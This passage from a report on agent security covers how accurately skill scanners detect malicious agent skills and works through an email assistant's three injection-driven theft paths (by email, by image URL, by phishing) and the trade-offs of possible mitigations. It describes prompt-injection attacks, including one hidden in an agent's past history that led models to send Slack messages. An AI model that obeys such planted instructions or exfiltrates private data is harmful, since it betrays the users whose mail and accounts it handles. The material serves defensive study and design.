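The reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that none of the three scanners had flagged. A rule that blocked only skills with several alarms would miss even more, since it would also let through most of what a single scanner had found. These rates come from 276 skills whose exact files the researchers could recover, and may not hold for the whole registry of about 65,000.

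### Error rates depend on the test

In the largest test of accuracy, *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran SkillSpector without its model on 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills from public collections. The scanner gave a "do not install" verdict to 3.3% of the malicious skills and to four harmless ones (0.2%). In Workloft's trial, also without the model, it rejected 15 of 53 skills (28%).

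The main difference is probably the scanner's input. Wang and colleagues gave it only the instruction file from each skill, so its rules for scripts had little to match. Workloft scanned installed skills along with their scripts, and several of those skills were guides to writing plugins, which naturally cover running code.

Cisco's skill scanner has had an even wider range of results:

| Skills tested | Set-up | Malicious skills found | Harmless skills flagged |
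|---|---|---|---|
| 7,505 malicious, 2,235 harmless | Instruction file only, no model; only high or critical alerts count | 6% | 0.8% |
| 80 malicious, 60 harmless | No model; any alert counts | 91% | 55% |
| The same 140 skills | Small model added | 85% | 67% |
| SkillTrustBench, a public benchmark | With a model | 97% | 54% |

The first row comes from Wang and colleagues, the next two from *The Devil Wears Markdown* and the last from *SkillSentry* (2026). Depending on the row, the scanner misses nearly every malicious skill or flags more than half of all harmless ones. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports that, of 65 malicious skills in a human-reviewed sample, the scanner found 10 and SkillSpector found 13. A percentage from one study is therefore weak evidence of how a scanner will do elsewhere.

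Developers' own tests can be even less informative. SkillFortify's developer reports in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) that the scanner flagged none of 270 harmless skills, but he had generated those skills to contain nothing malicious, and he notes that this affects the result. SkillFortify flagged 45% of the 2,235 harmless skills in the larger test.

Adding a model doesn't reliably help either. In the third row of the table, an 8-billion-parameter model made both error rates worse. But in *AgentTrap* (2026), a model that read the skill files flagged 80 of 91 malicious skills and 2 of 50 harmless ones, while pattern rules flagged 31 and 7. How the scanner uses the model also matters. The scanner in *Scan Before You Install* has a model check each possible finding against the skill's files before reporting it. This cut false alarms from 33.5% to 4.6%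 of harmless skills, while recall fell only from 96.5% to 96.0%. SCAN-MCP's filters, by comparison, discarded about a quarter of the real flaws.

### What the skill can reach

Much of the remaining uncertainty is about things outside the skill's folder. A skill can list the tools it needs, but *Scan Before You Install* assumes that this list doesn't restrict the skill, because the agent's permission settings determine what is allowed. As with a tool, the danger depends on the agent. For example, an instruction to message the contract to a stranger will fail if the purchasing assistant can message only colleagues.

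A skill's risk also depends on which other skills are installed. The same study found two harmless skills from different developers, one that searches an agent's past conversations and one that posts to the chat service Slack. The study's check of individual skills had reported nothing in either. The researchers hid an instruction in a web page that an agent had read in an earlier session. When the agent later searched its history, the search returned the instruction, and the Slack skill gave the agent a way to send messages. GPT-5.2-Codex followed the instruction in 2 of 12 runs, and another model, GLM-5, followed it in 7 of 12.

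A scanner can also test whether a skill needs the access it uses. *SkillSentry* presents one that runs an agent with and without the skill to see which effects the skill causes, then checks whether the advertised task requires them. The currency converter needs to contact its exchange-rate service, but not to open the salary file. On SkillTrustBench, the scanner flagged 96% of harmful skills and 4% of harmless ones.

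Running a skill can help scanners judge it, even if the run is restricted. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, a group of models that judged skills from their content alone found 54 of the 80 malicious ones and flagged 21 of the 60 harmless ones. With a record of what happened in a sandbox, they found 63 of the malicious skills and flagged 5 of the harmless ones. Sandbox runs take longer than reading files, and they may miss an attack that waits for a particular date or request.

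### Who published it, and what can change

Information about the publisher can explain behaviour that looks suspicious in isolation. Holzbauer and colleagues took 2,887 cases in which two scanners had flagged a skill, and had a model compare each skill with the software project around it. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. However, the model saw only short extracts from a few files, and an attacker could build a convincing project around a malicious skill. Human reviewers checked 18 of the flagged projects and found all harmless, but a sample that small is still compatible with up to about 15% being malicious.

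Skills from reputable projects can still contain mistakes. *Scan Before You Install* examined 1,587 skills from 75 of the most popular projects on GitHub and confirmed 41 distinct vulnerabilities, none of which appeared deliberate. One skill told the agent to treat a bug report as its specification and work without pausing for approval, although strangers can write bug reports. Many skills have no reputation to check. Xiong and Zhang found that ClawHub named an owner for 99.8% of its skills, but 78% had neither a star nor a comment.

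A skill's publisher can also change after a scan. Many skills listed on the marketplaces Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory stay in their authors' GitHub projects, and the marketplaces' installers fetch them from there. If an author abandons an account name, someone else may be able to register it and put different files at the same address. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills exposed this way, including one with 2,032 downloads, and reserved the names to keep attackers out. ClawHub distributes its own copies, which reduces this risk.

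Comparing fingerprints can reveal changes to a skill's files, as Snyk's check does for tool descriptions, but some skills also load text that was never in the folder. In a hand-checked set of 52 skills, the scanner in *Scan Before You Install* missed one of nine known flaws. The skill with that flaw downloaded content during installation, and the agent treated that content as standing instructions in later sessions. A scanner could download the same content and check it, but the server might send something different to the next user.

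## From findings to recommendations: an email assistant worked through

After a scanner reports its findings, someone has to decide what to change. Security teams already have more recommendations than they can easily sort through. *Securing Agentic AI* surveys 20 frameworks and guides, one of which has 63 controls for digital identity alone. Many give only high-level principles, and few set out the steps a team should take.

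In June 2026, the agency released the final version of its own advice on securing agents, a set of voluntary measures for their owners, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). Owners still have to choose among the measures, and a scanner's map of the agent can show which changes would break dangerous paths.

### Three dangerous paths

Consider an assistant that reads a user's new mail, including mail from strangers, searches the user's private inbox and sends mail from the user's account. It shows the user summaries in a window that loads images from the web. A map of this assistant would include three dangerous paths, each starting with a stranger's hostile message:

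- **Theft by email:** the message tells the model to search the inbox for bank details, and the model sends what it finds to the attacker.
- **Theft by image:** the model searches the inbox in the same way, then puts an image in its summary whose web address contains the bank details. When the window loads the image, the details reach the attacker's server.
- **Phishing:** the model sends the user's contacts a fraudulent message from the user's account. This needs nothing from the inbox.

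Data theft through an image is easy to overlook because the assistant never calls its tool for sending mail. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that the attack on ChatGPT's long-term memory worked this way, with the app displaying an invisible image whose URL contained the user's data.

The Frontier Model Forum describes theft by email and suggests three ways to prevent it. One is to let the assistant process mail only from trusted senders. This cuts all three paths at the start if the filter covers both old and new mail. Otherwise a hostile message that arrived last month can still reach the model as a search result. Some risk remains on every path, since a trusted sender may forward a stranger's text or lose control of their account. The assistant also can no longer help with mail from new customers, which is a major drawback for the user.

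Another option is to limit the assistant's inbox access, for example to a single folder. If the folder contains nothing confidential, this reduces both kinds of theft. The limit has to cover unread mail too. An assistant that summarises twenty new messages together has all twenty in its context, and one of them could contain an instruction to forward the other nineteen. Phishing remains possible, and the user can no longer ask the assistant to find an old contract.

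The owner could instead allow the assistant to send mail only to approved recipients. This blocks theft by email, because a message to the attacker's address fails whatever the model has read. Theft by image still works, and so does phishing if the approved list is the user's address book, because the victims are on it. The user also has to write to anyone new without the assistant's help.

### The cheapest set of changes

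Two further changes could help. The window could stop loading images from the web, and the user could approve each message before it goes out. Suppose the owner gives each change a cost for lost usefulness and extra work. The numbers here are invented, and the table assumes that each change works perfectly:

| Change | Cost | Theft by email | Theft by image | Phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted senders only | 9 | cut | cut | cut |
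| One harmless folder only | 6 | cut | cut | open |
| Approved recipients only | 2 | cut | open | open |
| No images from the web | 1 | open | cut | open |
| User approves each message | 5 | cut | open | cut |

Five changes can form 2⁵ = 32 sets, so a scanner can try them all. Blocking images and requiring approval is the least burdensome set that cuts every path, with a total burden of 1 + 5 = 6. Without approval, the least burdensome choice is to accept only trusted senders, which has a burden of 9.

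Thirty possible changes would give over a billion sets to choose from. Because one change can cut several paths, choosing among them is a version of the set cover problem, which no known method solves both exactly and quickly in every large case. If each change blocked just one link on the map, this would be the minimum cut problem, which computers solve quickly.

A common shortcut is to keep picking the change with the lowest cost per newly cut path. In this example, it would choose blocking images, then approved recipients, then user approval for the remaining phishing path, for a total cost of 8. Approval makes the recipient list redundant, so the scanner should finish by checking for changes it can drop.

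However, dropping the recipient list may be a mistake if approval is unreliable. If the user wrongly approves one hostile message in five, approval alone lets through a fifth of the stolen data that the model tries to email out. Keeping the recipient list costs 2 more and stops those messages too. A fifth of the phishing messages would still go out, so an owner who is especially worried about phishing might pay 9 for the trusted-sender filter.

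After making the changes, the owner should scan again, because attackers may find a way around a new rule. Suppose the approved list is the user's address book, and the assistant has a tool for adding contacts. A hostile message could get the model to add the attacker's address and then send the stolen mail there. Adding a contact looked harmless in the first scan, but under the new rule it is a step in a dangerous tool chain. The owner can break the chain by keeping the approved list where the assistant can't edit it.

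The tester next runs a dynamic test with an invented bank statement in the inbox as bait, and has to watch requests for images as well as outgoing mail. The tester should also run ordinary tasks, such as answering a customer or finding an invoice, before and after the changes. If the assistant can no longer do half of them, its users will probably look for a way to switch the restrictions off.

### Meta's Rule of Two

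A scanner can also make recommendations from a fixed rule, without any costs. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes one that is meant to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. In a single session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

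An agent that needs all three properties should work only under supervision, such as human approval. They resemble the lethal trifecta, but property C also includes actions such as deleting files, so the rule covers some harms other than data theft.

Meta's main example is an email assistant, and its remedies closely match the Frontier Model Forum's. Once a scanner has labelled the tools, it can apply the rule just by counting the properties. The count doesn't show which property to give up, and Meta leaves that choice to the developer. Its examples include a travel assistant that keeps A and B. A person confirms each booking, and the assistant opens only web addresses from trusted sources, never ones it constructed. A similar limit on the email assistant would block data theft through images. Meta's internal coding agent keeps B and C, so it filters what it reads by author.

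An agent may also switch between configurations during a session. In Meta's example, an agent first uses the internet without access to internal systems, then gains access to them but permanently loses the ability to communicate. The email assistant could likewise read a stranger's message and look up the stranger's company on the web, then lose the ability to browse the web, load remote images and send email. Only then would it search the inbox and write a draft. Any hostile text would still be in its context, but private data could leave only in a draft that the user reads before sending. The reverse order would be unsafe, because private mail would already be in the context when the assistant went online.

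Phishing is an awkward case for the rule because it needs A and C but no private data. The rule forbids that combination only if the user's mail account counts as a sensitive system. Meta lists phishing messages to friends among the possible attacks on its email assistant, so a scanner should probably label as sensitive any account that sends messages in someone's name.

Meta also warns that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes, excessive permissions or false statements in its replies. The rule can also fail if the user confirms a request without reading it. It is hard to apply to agents that run in the background, since nobody may be there to approve their actions.

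### How agent-bom ranks findings

A company with many agents has to decide which finding to deal with first. The scanner agent-bom ranks findings by what a compromised part can reach. As agent-bom's *Blast Radius* explains, when a software package has a published flaw, the scanner finds the MCP servers that depend on the package, the agents that connect to those servers, and the credentials and tools an attacker could use through those agents.

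It then scores the flaw from 0 to 10. The factors include the flaw's standard severity rating, the estimated probability that someone will exploit it, and whether the US government's cybersecurity agency lists it as already exploited. They also include the number of agents affected, the number of exposed credentials and the range of available tools.

Suppose the email assistant's MCP server uses a package with a flaw rated 6.5 for severity, and another agent, which resizes public photographs, uses one with a flaw rated 9. The first flaw could expose the mailbox password and the sending tool, while the second exposes no credentials. A list ordered by severity would put the photograph agent first, but one ordered by reach might put the email assistant first. The type of flaw matters too. According to agent-bom, a flaw counts as exposing credentials if it lets an attacker run code, but not if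 it only makes a service unavailable.

Such a ranking depends on the accuracy of the map behind it. In agent-bom's demonstration, a path runs from a document-processing agent through an MCP server to an image library with a known flaw. Dashed lines mark links that the scanner has modelled but not observed. According to the documentation, a path on the graph doesn't prove that anyone has exploited it, or even that the code has run.

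Missing links are more dangerous because they can produce a reassuring report. A basic agent-bom scan covers only one code repository. If the email assistant's MCP settings are elsewhere, the scan can check the repository's packages but may not find the mail server, its credentials or the sending tool. Agent-bom warns about incomplete evidence because of gaps like this. The instructions reproduced on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, advise users to read the coverage gaps alongside the verdict, then apply a reviewed fix and scan again.

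The blast radius score also starts from a published flaw in a package, but none of the email assistant's three dangerous paths involves such a flaw, so a team could update every package and still leave all three open.

### Why a scanner can't yet write the permissions reliably

A scanner could easily write a fixed rule such as "load no images from the web", but permissions that depend on the task are much harder to write. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contrasts agents with Android apps. An app usually does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent's task depends on what the user asks for, so the permissions it needs are harder to list in advance.

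A user might ask the email assistant to send last year's invoices to an accountant, which requires searching the inbox and emailing one person. Later, the user might ask it to tell everyone that a meeting has moved, which requires emailing many people but no search. A single set of permissions broad enough for both tasks would also let the assistant send the invoices to everyone.

Users also state what they want in ordinary language. If a user tells the assistant not to share anything sensitive with the accountant, a formal policy needs a definition of "sensitive". A medical bill may be sensitive and also be what the accountant needs for a tax claim. The software that enforces the policy receives only a request to send certain text to a certain address, without the reasons for it.

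The paper proposes that a policy is correct only if it allows exactly what the user's instructions allow in every situation the agent can reach. This is difficult to check because someone has to define the terms that the instructions leave open. Any program that compares the two also has to interpret ordinary language, so it may be wrong too. If the task changes along the way, the policy has to change with it and still match what the user meant.

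Language models can draft such policies, but evidence on how well they do it is mixed. *RAISE* (Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) reports that even leading models often write access rules that don't match the intended permissions. It provides 5,800 scenarios for training and testing models to write rules in Cedar, a formal policy language. Models without this training rarely wrote valid Cedar, but when they did, their reasoning was often correct. Each scenario comes with a verified policy to compare against, but a user's new request to an email assistant doesn't.

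Which model writes the policy, and when, also matters. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that the process is circular when the model that needs permission also writes the rules. If the email assistant's model wrote its policy after reading a hostile message, the message might cause it to approve the attacker's address. Asking the user to approve the policy reduces this risk but gives them more to read. Ready-made permissions for common tasks, such as replying to one person, are easier to check but less flexible.

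*ActGov* (2026) limits the model to proposing policies before the agent is deployed. An automated check then looks for gaps and conflicts in the rules, and each counterexample it finds leads to a revision. The check can show that rules contradict each other, but it can't show that they match what people want if nobody has written that down precisely.

*Sapien* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that current models can write detailed policies that provide strong protection without people writing or auditing them. Its system writes a policy from each trusted user request and enforces it on the agent's tool calls. The evaluation checks whether a policy would permit any attack by an agent under an attacker's full control, which is stricter than trying a fixed set of hostile prompts.

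This result weakens the case for having a person write every permission. Basing the policy only on the trusted request also helps with the circularity, since a stranger's message doesn't contribute to the policy. But a policy that blocks theft by outsiders can still fail to match the request, for example by letting the accountant receive three years of invoices instead of one. If an assistant has access to confidential mail, its owner still has good reason to check some policies by hand.

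A developer can also redesign the agent so that it needs less trust. The Frontier Model Forum describes CaMeL, a design that turns the user's request into a short program and tracks where each piece of data came from. For the email assistant, the program might find an invoice, extract the total and send it to the accountant. Hostile text in the invoice couldn't add a step or change the recipient, but it might still make the assistant extract a false total.

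### Temporary permissions and approval fatigue

Under adaptive least privilege, an agent receives a permission only when a task requires it and loses it immediately afterwards. To answer the accountant, the email assistant would get access to last year's invoices and permission to send one message to one address. If a hostile message arrived an hour later, the assistant would no longer have either permission. Hostile instructions hidden in an invoice could still interfere during the task, but they couldn't make the assistant send the invoices to anyone else.

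The Frontier Model Forum treats this as an open research question, partly because it works poorly for recurring tasks. The Forum's example is an agent that updates a calendar every day from the user's inbox. The user has to either renew the permission each day or let it become permanent.

Many organisations already use a slower version. In the survey for *Securing Agentic AI*, agents often started in read-only mode and gained narrow permissions to make changes as they proved reliable. The email assistant could spend its first month writing drafts that the user sends. The owner would then have a record of which recipients and folders it needs.

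Every approval takes some of the user's attention. The Frontier Model Forum warns that some users may click through requests without reading them, which would create an illusion of oversight, though it doesn't measure how often this happens. Suppose the assistant sends 40 messages a day and one in 10,000 results from an attack. On average, the user would approve harmless messages for about 250 days before a hostile one appeared, and might well have stopped reading carefully by then.

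The assistant could instead ask for approval only if a message goes to a new address or contains something from the inbox search. If this reduced the requests from 40 a day to four, the user would be more likely to read them. But this rule would let phishing messages through, because they go to existing contacts and contain nothing from the inbox, so the assistant would also need to ask whenever a stranger's text might have influenced the message. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites recent work that tracks untrusted data through an agent's plans and reduces approval requests while keeping the agent useful.

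### Whether people carry out the recommendations

A large public record shows what happens to AI-found flaws in ordinary software. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to help selected organisations find flaws in important software with its Claude models. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), finding flaws had become so much faster by May that the main limit on progress was how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them.

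The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) publishes for open-source software gives these totals as of 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

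Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the reported findings. The share is lower in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists findings individually. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 entries marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. By that count, about 4% have a fix.

Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the 629 include every finding that the maintainers have released a fix for, even if they never replied to the report, while the 217 include only those the ledger marks as fixed. The higher number is the better measure of how many flaws have a patch, although many users may not have installed it yet.

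Many of the reports are recent, so both percentages may rise. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that the ledger grew from 2,736 entries to 7,349 between 8 September and 2 November, while the number marked fixed rose by 15. But the recent reports explain only part of the low rate, because even if all 217 fixes belonged to entries from before 8 September, only about 8% of those entries would be marked fixed.

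The quality of the reports also matters. By early November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had published 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner. They had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, had confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers don't plan to fix. It also excludes reports sent to maintainers without review.

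Cornelißen runs a smaller AI-assisted service that has reported 120 findings in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He attributes this to checking every finding and sending evidence that the maintainer can reproduce. His service averages eight findings per project and Anthropic about 7.5, so the number of reports per project doesn't explain the difference in fix rates. It might be explained by the types of flaw and the projects' resources.

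The published findings on Anthropic's dashboard are ordinary software flaws, such as memory errors in the office program LibreOffice, so these rates may not apply to agents. The owner of an email assistant can restrict its recipients in minutes, without waiting for a volunteer to write a patch. But restricting recipients limits what users can do, which a patch for a memory error usually doesn't, so owners may put off the change.

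To measure how much safer an agent has become, someone has to attack it before and after the changes, because counting fixes doesn't measure this. Wicaksono and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they rewrote an agent's prompts, and transferred attacks then succeeded far less often. A trial with the email assistant could give one group of owners a scanner's recommendations and another general security guidance, with the same time to make changes. Testers who didn't know which group an assistant belonged to could then attack all of them and check how well each still handled ordinary mail.
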